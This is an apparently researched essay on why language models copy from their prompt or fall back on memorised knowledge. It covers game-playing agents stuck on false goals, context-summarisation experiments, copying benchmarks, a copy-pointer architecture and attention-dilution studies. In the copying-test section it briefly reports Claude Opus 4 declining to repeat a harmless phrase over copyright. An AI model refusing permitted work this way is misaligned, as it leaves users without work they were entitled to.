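The search probably lasted so long because the agent wrote its mistake down. If the model recalls the Tea once and enters "find the Tea" as its main goal, that goal is then in the prompt at every turn. After 100 turns, a summary mentions the search, and after 1,000 turns that summary becomes part of a shorter one. The second copy of Gemini, which criticizes the agent's play, reads the same context, so it may suggest better places to search instead of questioning the goal.

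The Gemini Team call this context poisoning. False information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries, and can take a very long time to remove. They report that the critic itself caused some fixations. They also link context poisoning to the repeated moves, since an agent with an impossible goal keeps trying the same things.

In this way, a recall error becomes a copying error. The model first produced the Tea from its weights, but afterward the Tea was in its prompt, and models normally follow the prompt, as Jeripity Venkata found. The usual checks can no longer distinguish the two sources, because the phrase is in the prompt and the model might also produce it without the prompt.

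An instruction to ignore prior knowledge therefore probably has to be in the prompt from the start, because once the goal of finding the Tea is in the notes, a model that relies only on its prompt will still look for it.

Breunig calls the Tea his favorite example of context poisoning. He uses "context distraction" to describe what happens when a context grows so long that the model focuses on it at the expense of what it learned in training. The repeated moves may be an example of context distraction. The Tea error, however, came from the model's training, and paying more attention to the game might have helped.

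### A model that never left the house

Agents can also get stuck with a short history. In *ORAK*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 12 video games, including *Pokémon Red*. The prompt contained a text description of the game's current state, a summary of recent events and a list of recent moves. The *Pokémon Red* score was the percentage of 12 story events the model reached, from leaving the player's house to defeating the first major opponent.

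OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0, which means it never got out of the house. It kept moving down, and Park and colleagues think it was relying on prior knowledge or intuition about where the exit would be instead of adapting to the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, GPT-5 scored 88.9 and human beginners averaged 86.1. o3-mini did well at some other games, with the best score of any model on the number puzzle *2048* and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*.

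Most buildings in the game have their door at the bottom of the room, so o3-mini's assumption had some basis. But in the upstairs bedroom, the exit is a staircase near the top right corner. If o3-mini was still in that room, moving down took it away from the stairs. This looks like parametric fallback, but Park and colleagues inferred the cause from the moves. The prompt also listed recent moves, so after a few steps down, o3-mini may have been copying its earlier moves. Turning the map upside down would help to separate these explanations. A model relying on memory of where exits usually are would still begin by moving down, toward where the stairs would now be.

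The same ambiguity appears in *Her Story*, a game in which the player searches a database of police interviews by keyword. GPT-4o-mini kept searching for words such as "alibi", "evidence" and "witness", although its prompt listed its earlier searches with an instruction not to repeat them. It viewed 21% of the clips, compared with 64% for GPT-4o. The repeated words were in its context, but they are also typical of police cases, much as "the", "an" and "a" are typical of English.

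Park and colleagues also tested whether an agent does better if it first reviews its last action, which is roughly what Zhang's critic was for. In *Pokémon Red*, this raised GPT-4o's score from 33.3 to 36.1. With 12 events and three runs, that difference amounts to one additional event in one run, though they conclude that such reflection plays a crucial role in the game.

### Keeping the context short

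One remedy for copying from a long history is to shorten it. The harness can replace old steps with a summary or start a fresh session from written notes. It can also give a subtask to another copy of the model with only the information needed for that subtask, as Zhang did with the puzzles.

Belcak and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked normally until its context reached a set threshold between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. It then wrote a recap, and the harness started a new conversation that contained only the instructions, the task and the recap. In the most extreme version, this happened after every action. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified (reported problems in real software projects) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

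| Benchmark and model | Full history | Recap at the best threshold | Recap after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 82.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

The middle column shows the best of four thresholds, so its scores are slightly inflated. Across six benchmarks of this kind, recaps at a threshold changed the scores by between −3.7 and +5.6 points, so they did little harm to these two models. But the results don't show that recaps prevent repetition, because the researchers measured tasks solved, not repeated actions. With full history, the median run in the table also used only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens of context, far below the length at which Gemini began to repeat itself.

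Shortening the context lowered scores in some cases. On FRAMES, where an agent must combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, both models lost one to four points at every threshold. Smaller open models were more sensitive to shortening. Qwen3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified at the lowest threshold, mostly because it wrote so much that it made little progress between recaps.

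For long documents, Belcak and colleagues stored the text in files that the agent could search, so only excerpts entered its context. On RULER with 256K and 500K tokens, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 65.5% to 96.4%. But the agent could have used its command-line tools to count the words with a program, which would not make the model itself better at aggregation. On questions about sets of real documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only one point, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% to 84%.

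### What summaries lose and keep

A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, and a summary of summaries loses more. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that observes a long series of coin tosses. If its summaries have a fixed length, it must eventually lose some of the results, and then it can't reliably say how the 50th toss came out. Their solution is to keep the full record in a file and let the agent look things up.

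Claude agents playing Pokémon have deleted important notes. According to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, an early version deleted everything it had written about a cave because it wrongly concluded that it had got through. A viewer commenting on Bradshaw's post recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 once wrote a note on what a floor switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory.

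Summaries can also preserve irrelevant or false information. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries overemphasize whatever occurs often in the history, even if it no longer matters. An agent that has walked in a circle 40 times might then start its new session with a summary mostly about the circle. A summary can also retain a false goal, and a short context may contain less text that contradicts it. Zhang's agent looked for the Tea for hours despite regular summaries.

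Their recap instructions address both problems. For software tasks, the agent has to list failed approaches it should not repeat and distinguish what it has observed from unverified ideas. In the Pokémon case, the failed searches could have gone on that list, and the Tea might have been marked as an unverified idea. But the model would still have had to recognize that it had never seen the Tea in this game. The scores also don't separate the effect of these instructions from that of the rest of the recap.

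### Do newer agents still get stuck?

Game-playing agents still got stuck in 2026, sometimes for months. Bradshaw's post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 took just over 50,000 steps in one office building, after taking 29,000 to reach that point in the game. It had to pick up a key card from the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the card for an unimportant character. In a later building it took 112,000 steps and kept writing mistakes into its notes, which is how context poisoning starts. It took about 70% of its steps in these two buildings, out of 230,000 by the time of *Claude Plays Pokemon: Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, when it was stuck again. That post still describes Opus 4.5 as better than earlier versions at noticing loops and getting out of them.

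Claude Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months because it didn't recognize the switches on the floor. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Bradshaw's post describes it as quicker to notice that something isn't working and try something else, but says this is very difficult to quantify. Opus 4.7 could also see the switches, and the harness let it save screenshots and enter longer sequences of button presses. Its readiness to change plans also slowed it down, as one viewer noted, because it often left puzzles it could have solved and lost time traveling between them.

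Google's newer models have also improved. Zhang later ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro against each other in *Pokémon Crystal*. Gemini 3 Pro finished the game with all 16 badges, which players earn by winning major battles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*. In October 2026, four Gemini 4 agents beat *Minecraft*, a game about building and survival, without human help. *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours* (Leong, 2026) reports that the agents had no game-specific modifications. *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) describes how they shared tips, threats and mistakes. Sharing mistakes may help for the same reason that listing failed approaches in a recap does. These successes don't show how often the agents repeated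 themselves, so the newer models may copy less from a long history, or they may just be better at the games.

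## Tests in which copying is the right answer

Sometimes the task is to repeat the prompt, and models can get that wrong too. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber told models to "Simply replicate the following text, output the exact same text". The text was one word, such as "apple", repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. All the models got worse as the text grew longer.

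Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. But it published the code for its tests. The newest models it tested were Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025.

### One different word among thousands

Hong and colleagues used texts of 12 lengths, from 25 to 10,000 words, and seven pairs of words, including "golden" and "Golden", and "orange" and "run". In texts of up to 100 words, they tried the different word in every position. In longer texts, they tried it at regular intervals. This made 1,090 prompts for each pair. They switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and let each model write up to twice as many tokens as the input contained.

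Each copy's score is based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to the length of the text. Getting the different word wrong hardly affects this score, since a model that writes "apple" 1,000 times and leaves out the "s" of "apples" makes one error in about 6,000 characters. Writing too much lowers the score far more. A model that continues to the output limit produces about twice the right amount of text and loses about half its score.

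Because the score is relative to length, it would stay level if a model got the same share of words wrong at every length. The decline suggests that errors became more frequent in longer texts, or that one error could make everything after it wrong.

| Error | Examples |
|---|---|
| too many words | Claude models often repeated the common word until they reached the output limit |
| too few words | GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words at 50 to 250, about the right number at 500 and too few beyond that |
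| different word in the wrong place | Claude and GPT models placed it correctly more often when it came early in the text |
| refusal or no attempt | 4.21% of tasks for Qwen3-8B, 2.89% for Claude Opus 4 and 2.55% for GPT-4.1 |
| words absent from the input | GPT-4.1 nano wrote "san Francisco" with a small "s", and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced unrelated text |

Hong and colleagues left refusals out of the scores. Claude Opus 4 sometimes objected that the different word was a mistake in the text. It once declined to repeat "San Francisco" because of copyright, but correctly reported that the phrase occurred 24 times, so it had evidently read the text.

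Gemini 2.5 Pro was copying a 10,000-word text of "orange" when it switched to unrelated text, apparently part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. Qwen3-8B, given 5,000 words of "golden", wrote that it needed to chill out and might go to the beach. A pure copying task can produce both of the errors from the word-counting tests. A model that keeps writing "apple" when the task requires it to stop is repeating the prompt, and the web address presumably came from Gemini's weights.

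Attention sinks may be involved here as well. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) identified the circuit that makes models attend so heavily to the first token. They found that long repetitions disrupt this circuit, and the model then drifts into unrelated text. A targeted change to the circuit fixed the problem without making the model worse overall. Hsieh and colleagues suspected that sinks caused unwanted copying in Yi-34B, whereas here a disrupted sink seems to stop copying that the user wants.

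The wrong word counts may have another cause. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) cites a proof by Barbero et al. that a model's internal representations of a repetitive text collapse. If 5,000 and 5,001 repetitions of "apple" produce almost the same internal state, the model can't reliably stop at the right count.

### Newer models still make copying errors

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. The models had to copy strings of 128 to about 4,100 characters that used only two different symbols, or rewrite a list of 200 to 500 numbers as a Python list. All five failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%.

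The scoring was much stricter than Chroma's, because a single wrong symbol made the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each symbol right 99.9% of the time will copy a 1,000-symbol string perfectly only 37% of the time. Also, DeepSeek and Qwen ran without reasoning, and Gemini ran with little.

Repetition also lowered accuracy in all three models that Wen and colleagues tested, even with the length fixed at 1,000 symbols. They attribute this to how models copy. A model can copy by position, writing the 500th symbol by looking up the 500th symbol of the input, or by context, finding where the last few symbols occurred before and writing whatever came next. Copying by context fails when the same few symbols occur in several places. In "01100111", for example, "011" is followed once by 0 and once by 1. Small models that the researchers trained on this task used a mixture of the two methods.

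Copying by context may also have led Yi-34B to repeat its worked example. The same mechanism could therefore make a model copy instead of counting, and also make it lose its place in tasks that do require copying.

Wen and colleagues gave each token two position numbers, one for its line and one for its place within the line, to make copying by position easier. If the copy starts on a new line, each symbol has nearly the same place in its line as the original. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this scheme on strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. It scored 92.0% on a 4K version of the test, while the same design with ordinary RoPE scored zero. The two models had about the same average on common-sense questions.

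In real documents, a model also has to work out where the passage begins and ends. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could copy exact passages from contracts, scientific papers and program code, as well as long random keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the random keys correctly but only 56.0% of the contract clauses. A model that can reproduce random characters can presumably reproduce legal English, so most of its contract errors probably came from choosing the wrong boundaries or from the required output format. This is consistent with the fine-tuning results, in which the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 16.3% to 96.5% on contracts after training on 658 examples.

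CopyGen, the remedy from Zhang and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and adds small components that control when to start copying, how far to continue and when to stop. At each token, they can raise or lower the score for continuing the copy. CopyGen raised the average share of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3% across three small models. A simpler rule, which always copied the longest matching continuation, scored 26.3%, with zero on both contracts and random keys. Making the models copy more therefore helped only when something also controlled where the copying stopped.

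### A model with its own copying component

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built copying into the model from the start of training. An ordinary model ends with a layer that gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Their design adds a second component that can point at an earlier token in the context. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. The final layer contains one extra entry, which means "copy". Its probability, c, sets how far the model relies on copying.
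2. The copying component compares the model's current state with its state at each earlier token, much as an attention head does, and divides 100% among those positions.
3. It adds up the shares of positions that hold the same token. If "walnut" occurs twice, with shares of 50% and 20%, it gets 70%.
4. An additional option, which the researchers also call a sink, allows the component to withdraw if nothing in the context fits. The probability of this option is s.
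5. The model mixes the two predictions.

The formula for the mixture is

P(token) = (1 − λ) × P(ordinary) + λ × P(copied), where λ = c × (1 − s)

Suppose c is 80% and s is 25%, so λ is 60%. If the ordinary layer gives "walnut" 5% and the copying component gives it 70%, its combined probability is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 70% = 44%.

The model trains on ordinary next-token prediction, without labels for when to copy. It learns to point at an earlier token because doing so makes the right token more probable. Web text contains many examples to learn from, since about 60% of the tokens in the training data had already occurred in the same 4,000-token context. In the largest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, the component adds 0.5% to the number of parameters and about 3% to the computation.

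Godey and Artzi tested three designs. Full attention lets every layer use the whole context. A sliding window limits each layer to the last 256 tokens. The hybrid combines both kinds of layer. The table gives scores for the 1.7B models without and with the copying component.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number, 1K to 64K tokens | 49.7 → 54.8 | 58.2 → 83.6 | 14.3 → 99.4 |
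| RULER, 4K to 16K | 33.6 → 39.6 | 33.2 → 37.8 | 7.9 → 29.2 |
| BABILong, up to 16K | 26.4 → 32.0 | 27.7 → 32.9 | 13.8 → 16.1 |
| LongBench, 16K | 10.4 → 12.2 | 9.5 → 14.3 | 7.4 → 13.4 |
| RULER common words, 4K | 34.7 → 60.8 | 51.6 → 38.9 | 16.0 → 44.4 |
| RULER frequent words, 4K | 53.3 → 40.3 | 42.3 → 38.0 | 26.0 → 48.0 |

On average, the component added 7.5 points on the two synthetic benchmarks, RULER and BABILong, and 4.1 points on LongBench, a collection of tasks with more realistic documents. The sliding-window model's gain on RULER accounts for nearly half of the 7.5, and the other five gains average 4.7 points. The LongBench scores are also very low, as expected from small models without instruction training. After such training, the gains on LongBench shrank to between 0.6 and 2.7 points.

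The component's effect is clearest in the hidden-number test. The sliding-window model alone found the number only when it was among the last 256 tokens. Adding the component let the model point directly at any earlier token, and it then found the number almost every time, even at 64K, 16 times the length it had trained on. The full-attention model could already use the whole context, and it scored close to 100% up to 4K with or without the component. At 8K the component raised its score from 48% to 84%, but from 16K onward both versions failed completely. The component can apparently give a model access to distant text it couldn't otherwise use, but it can't help once the rest of the model has stopped working.

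### Better copying does not reliably improve counting

Godey and Artzi report separate scores for the two counting tasks only at 4K tokens, where three of the six scores rose and three fell. The sliding-window model improved on both tasks, probably because it previously had access to only a small part of the list. The hybrid model got worse at both. On LongBench's counting task, which asks how many different passages a text contains, every version scored about 1% or less.

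The wrong answers aren't described, so it's unknown whether the component made the models copy the worked example more often. Measuring the probability of the "copy" entry would be useful here. If that probability rises sharply just before a model writes "lamp, river, coin", the model has selected "copy" when it should count.

Copying from worked examples is also the right approach on TREC, a LongBench task that gives the model questions labeled by category and asks it to label a new one. The correct label usually appears among the examples, so the model can copy its wording, though it still has to pick the right one. The copying component raised TREC scores by 16 to 29 points.

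Better copying explains only part of the gains. During training, corrections pass backward from the final layer into the rest of the model, and Godey and Artzi measured that over 99% of this signal is lost on the way. The copying component provides a second, wider path. When they blocked that path in a small full-attention model, only about a quarter of the improvement in next-token prediction remained. Models with the component also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy. But a better training signal alone can't explain the sliding-window model's hidden-number scores, because that model needed the component to reach the number.

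### Deciding when to copy

Copying is therefore a fault only when the task requires something else, and an increase in copying with length does not by itself show a fault. The models with a copying component relied on it more as ordinary documents grew longer, and their predictions kept improving, because a longer document contains more names and phrases that will occur again.

Suppressing all copying would therefore damage quotation, code editing and the use of evidence. Fang and colleagues saw lower scores when they penalized copying without also rewarding useful quotation. Encouraging copying everywhere would also harm some tasks, as the rule of always copying the longest match showed.

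A fair test of any remedy would ask two questions about the same prompt, which contains a worked example and a long list of nouns. One question would ask for the solution to the first exercise, and the other for the most common words in the list. A model that answers "lamp, river, coin" to both can copy but also does so when it shouldn't. A remedy that fixes the second answer but breaks the first has removed the ability to copy without teaching the model when to use it.

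## Experiments that separate length from competing text

A longer prompt usually contains both more tokens and more text that resembles the answer, so either could cause the score to fall. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the length fixed and changing the content of the extra text. When a model only has to find one fact, that content seems to matter more than length. Tens of thousands of neutral tokens can leave the score almost unchanged, while a single contradictory sentence lowers it a lot. When the model also has to reason from what it finds, length alone may lower the score somewhat.

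### How attention gets diluted

An attention head uses softmax to convert its match scores into shares of attention. A relevant token with score s gets

share = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^(score) over all the other tokens)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 and all the others score 0. Since e^10 is about 22,026 and e^0 is 1, its share in a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 22,026 / (22,026 + 999), or 96%. In longer prompts the same score earns a smaller share, which is called attention dilution. The table also shows what happens if some of the other tokens are rivals with high scores.

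| Tokens in the prompt | No rivals | One rival that scores 10 | 20 rivals that score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 49% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 15% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

One rival with a score of 10 receives as much attention as 22,026 neutral tokens combined. Rivals therefore make a big difference in the short prompt and almost none in the longest one, where neutral tokens already receive nearly all the attention.

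A model can compensate for a longer input by giving the relevant token a higher score. To keep half the attention, the token's score must exceed the others by about the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). That is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. But a head can't increase this gap indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, attention must spread out as the number of tokens grows.

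Distractors that score close to the relevant token limit its share of attention at any context length. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if m distractors score within Δ of the relevant token, its share is at most 1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ)). With 20 distractors and Δ = 1, the limit is 12%.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model trained to pick the relevant document out of a collection in its prompt. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 91% to 1%. Accuracy on web-search questions fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. Position numbers restarted in each document, so long distances weren't the cause. Accuracy rose to 20.0% when the researchers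 scaled up the attention scores for larger collections and let fewer documents compete.

But this test also mixes length with competition. The full collection had 24 documents per question that closely resembled the right one, while a collection of 500 had fewer than one on average. An ordinary search model, which compares each document with the question separately, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. Documents can't take attention from one another in such a model, so most of its decline must come from the added competitors.

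### Hiding the extra text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length itself hurts performance. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. They tested models on adding three of 50 listed numbers, school math, multiple-choice questions and writing code.

When the input was padded to 30,000 tokens with text from unrelated essays, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. The model recited and solved the problems in separate runs, so the result shows that it could find the evidence when asked to recite it, but not that it found the evidence while solving.

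Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and then refused to calculate x3 on the grounds that it did not have the value of x2. The model found the right fact but failed to use it, which is a different failure from copying the context or answering from memory.

Finally, they hid the filler completely. The attention calculation skipped every filler token, but the position numbers kept counting, so the evidence stayed as far from the question as before. The hidden tokens could neither dilute attention nor compete for it. Scores still fell on every task:

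| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| school math | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| writing code | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The smallest drop, 7.9 points for Mistral on code, is still more than a fifth of its score.

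Distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain the lower scores either. When Du and colleagues put the spaces first and the evidence right before the question, scores still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. To test a shorter prompt, they had Mistral recite the evidence for a math problem, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recited text. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

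Larger commercial models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly with 30,000 spaces in the prompt. On math, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 points, while Gemini's rose by 6.

One result suggests that hiding tokens is itself harmful. Llama lost 50 points on code when the filler was hidden, but only 19.4 when the filler consisted of visible spaces. If hiding the filler only removed a distraction, Llama should have lost fewer points with hidden filler than with visible spaces.

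### The same length with different content

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of length from that of competing text. Each prompt contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the prompt length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text, which was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (more statements about secret codes). In a third condition, Liu hid the filler using Du and colleagues' method.

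The five open models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2 families. Liu measured how much each kind of filler lowered the probability of the correct code. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its last column shows results at 32K tokens, with random numbers as the neutral text.

| Text around the statement | Accuracy | Probability of the right code, compared with no filler |
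|---|---|---|
| neutral, visible | 96% to 99% at 32K tokens | almost unchanged |
| neutral, hidden | 48% to 54% at 32K tokens | divided by 3.3 |
| competing, visible | 11% to 21% at 8K to 32K tokens | divided by 117 |

Three of the other models also did well with neutral text, though Liu tested them only up to 4K tokens. The exception, OLMo-2, had already dropped to 91% accuracy at 2K.

Qwen lost almost half its accuracy when the neutral text was hidden, but almost none when it was visible. Liu concludes that hidden tokens are not a fair test of length, because they create a gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training.

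The empty gap itself seems to be the problem. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) examines the rarity of long distances in training, but that rarity can't explain the difference, because the statement was equally far from the question in both conditions.

Liu also repeated Du and colleagues' hidden-token test on multiple-choice questions, and two models lost 11 to 18 points. To compare hidden and visible filler, Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the same kind of questions. It scored 59.1% with no filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% for neutral text, 53.9% for hidden text and 36.0% for blank spaces. Blank spaces did by far the most harm, although Du and colleagues had chosen them as the least distracting filler.

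These results weaken the case that length alone does harm, but they don't refute it. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on multiple-choice questions beyond 4K tokens. The essays that Du and colleagues used were also visible, ordinary text, and Llama's score for adding three numbers fell from 96% to below 40% once the prompt included about 7,000 tokens of them. Length may do little harm when a model looks up one code but a lot when it has to combine several facts.

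### Attention on the evidence

Liu also measured how strongly the models attended to the right statement. For each model, Liu chose the eight attention heads that attended to it most when there was no filler. On average, these heads gave it 51% to 77% of their attention without filler and 17% to 31% with competing text.

In 126,473 trials of up to 2,048 tokens, this share of attention (on a logarithmic scale) explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, depending on the model. Prompt length explained 2% to 8%. In the two models tested between 8K and 32K tokens, the share explained about a third of the variation and length explained 2% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of the right code barely fell until the share dropped to about 35%, and then it fell quickly.

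Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed, so this is a correlation. It also nearly disappears in prompts without a second code for the same object, where attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

### Similar text and contradictory text

Contradictions caused most of the damage in Liu's test. The program drew the objects at random from 51 nouns, so some of the competing statements gave the river a different code. A 2,048-token prompt had about three such statements, and a 32,768-token prompt had about 50. Nothing marked the original statement as the true one, so no reader could have known which code Liu wanted.

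In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. Guessing among the contradictory codes would be correct roughly a third of the time, if they occur at random. Statements about other objects' codes reduced accuracy only slightly. But every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more with competing text contained a contradiction, so the test can't show whether these statements become harmful in long prompts.

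The same problem affects a test by Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They placed a sentence containing a secret code among 50 other sentences, then replaced some of the others with decoys, which were copies of the code sentence that differed only in the number. The small model Gemma-3-4B scored 100% with no decoys, 67% with one and 33% with two. Guessing among the codes would give 50% with one decoy and 33% with two.

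In another test, they gave models 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked for a fact with a single right answer, such as the name of a character's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were unrelated. When every record had the same form ("Authoritative record: X's castle is Y"), Claude made four errors in 36 answers (88.9% accuracy) and GPT-4.1 made two in 60 (96.7%). Similar records that didn't contradict the right answer therefore lowered accuracy, but not by much.

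Related passages hurt performance more in ordinary question answering. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled prompts of up to 128K tokens with one passage that contained the answer and many that didn't. Some of those without the answer were on the same topic as the question, while the rest were random Wikipedia passages or a repeated sentence about green grass. The first 10% of related passages usually caused a disproportionate share of the decline in performance, including 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total decline in one set of questions.

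The softmax formula helps explain this pattern. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that find relevant text, related passages scored only 2 to 3 points below the correct passage, while the grass sentences scored 7 to 10 points below it. The average gap between related passages and grass sentences was 5.83 points, so a related token got about e^5.83, or 340, times as much attention as a grass token. When 10% of the filler was related, that 10% got about 97% of the attention given to filler.

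Yet Gao and colleagues also found an effect of length. When they shortened prompts from 131K to 47K tokens, removing random passages helped about as much as removing related ones, even though it left all the related passages in place. If competition for attention were the whole explanation, removing random passages should probably have helped less. The two methods gave different results only below 47K tokens, when the prompts shortened by removing related passages had almost none left.

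Smaller experiments also suggest that the content of the competing text matters. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 short passages per question. When they replaced 15 of the 19 closest competitors with less relevant passages of the same length, the share of exact answers rose from 24.5% to 30.5% for one model and from 22.0% to 26.5% for the other, though the second gain could be chance. Both models scored over 50% with the right passage alone, so most of the loss persisted, perhaps because four close competitors remained. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's performance fell as distractors became denser in prompts of the same length. In *Back to the Question* (2026), which tests models that read images, five distracting pictures lowered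 scores by 13.3 points, while five black rectangles of the same size lowered them by 3.2.

### How much irrelevant text costs newer models

In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested newer models on shortened prompts from BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts about people and objects in the text of old books. The original prompts were up to 32K tokens long, and Arjmandi cut them to a quarter of their length while keeping every relevant fact.

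| Model | Score with the full prompt | Score with most irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |

The two weaker models improved clearly, but the changes for the other two could be chance. In GraphWalks, a network test, the irrelevant links have exactly the same form as the relevant ones, but removing them made no statistically reliable difference for any of the four models. Irrelevant text may therefore do little to worsen the strongest models' performance at these lengths, even when it looks like the evidence.

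By contrast, when Arjmandi removed the middle of the BABILong prompts without regard to relevance, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%, because the facts needed to answer were usually gone. Shortening prompts this way measures the effect of losing evidence more than the effect of length.

### What this means for copying and recall

None of these experiments directly shows why a model copies a worked example or answers from memory. Plausibly, when the relevant text has less influence, something else determines the answer. That could be a fact stored in the weights or a strong cue to copy, such as a worked example.

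Dilution alone doesn't favor copying, however. If the relevant text scores 10 and the worked example scores 8, the relevant text gets e^2, or about 7.4, times as much attention at any prompt length, because neutral tokens shrink both shares by the same factor. Copying increases only if the relevant text loses proportionally more attention than the example does. This may happen in RULER's word-counting task, where each added noun competes with the common words but not with the repeated phrase that introduces the example's answer.

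Memory could gain more directly. Feed-forward layers don't divide up attention, so a longer prompt doesn't dilute the facts stored in them in the same way. Ghaffari and colleagues describe the decline with a simple upper limit:

accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × q^N

Here N is the number of distractors that seriously compete, q is the chance that a given one does not draw too much attention away from the evidence, and a is the model's accuracy when it can't use the evidence. If a is 40% and q is 99.9%, the limit is 94% with 100 such distractors, 62% with 1,000 and 40% with 10,000. If a is the closed-book baseline, this matches how Yi-34B's scores approached that baseline as its prompts grew. But the formula assumes such a floor rather than predicting it, and the floor could also come from guessing.

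Irrelevant text can also weaken a model's recall. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the score of "Berlin", which the model had to recall because it wasn't in the prompt. Across their tests, irrelevant text also raised the scores of its own words. When attention shifts away from the evidence, a model may therefore be more likely to copy and less likely to recall correctly.

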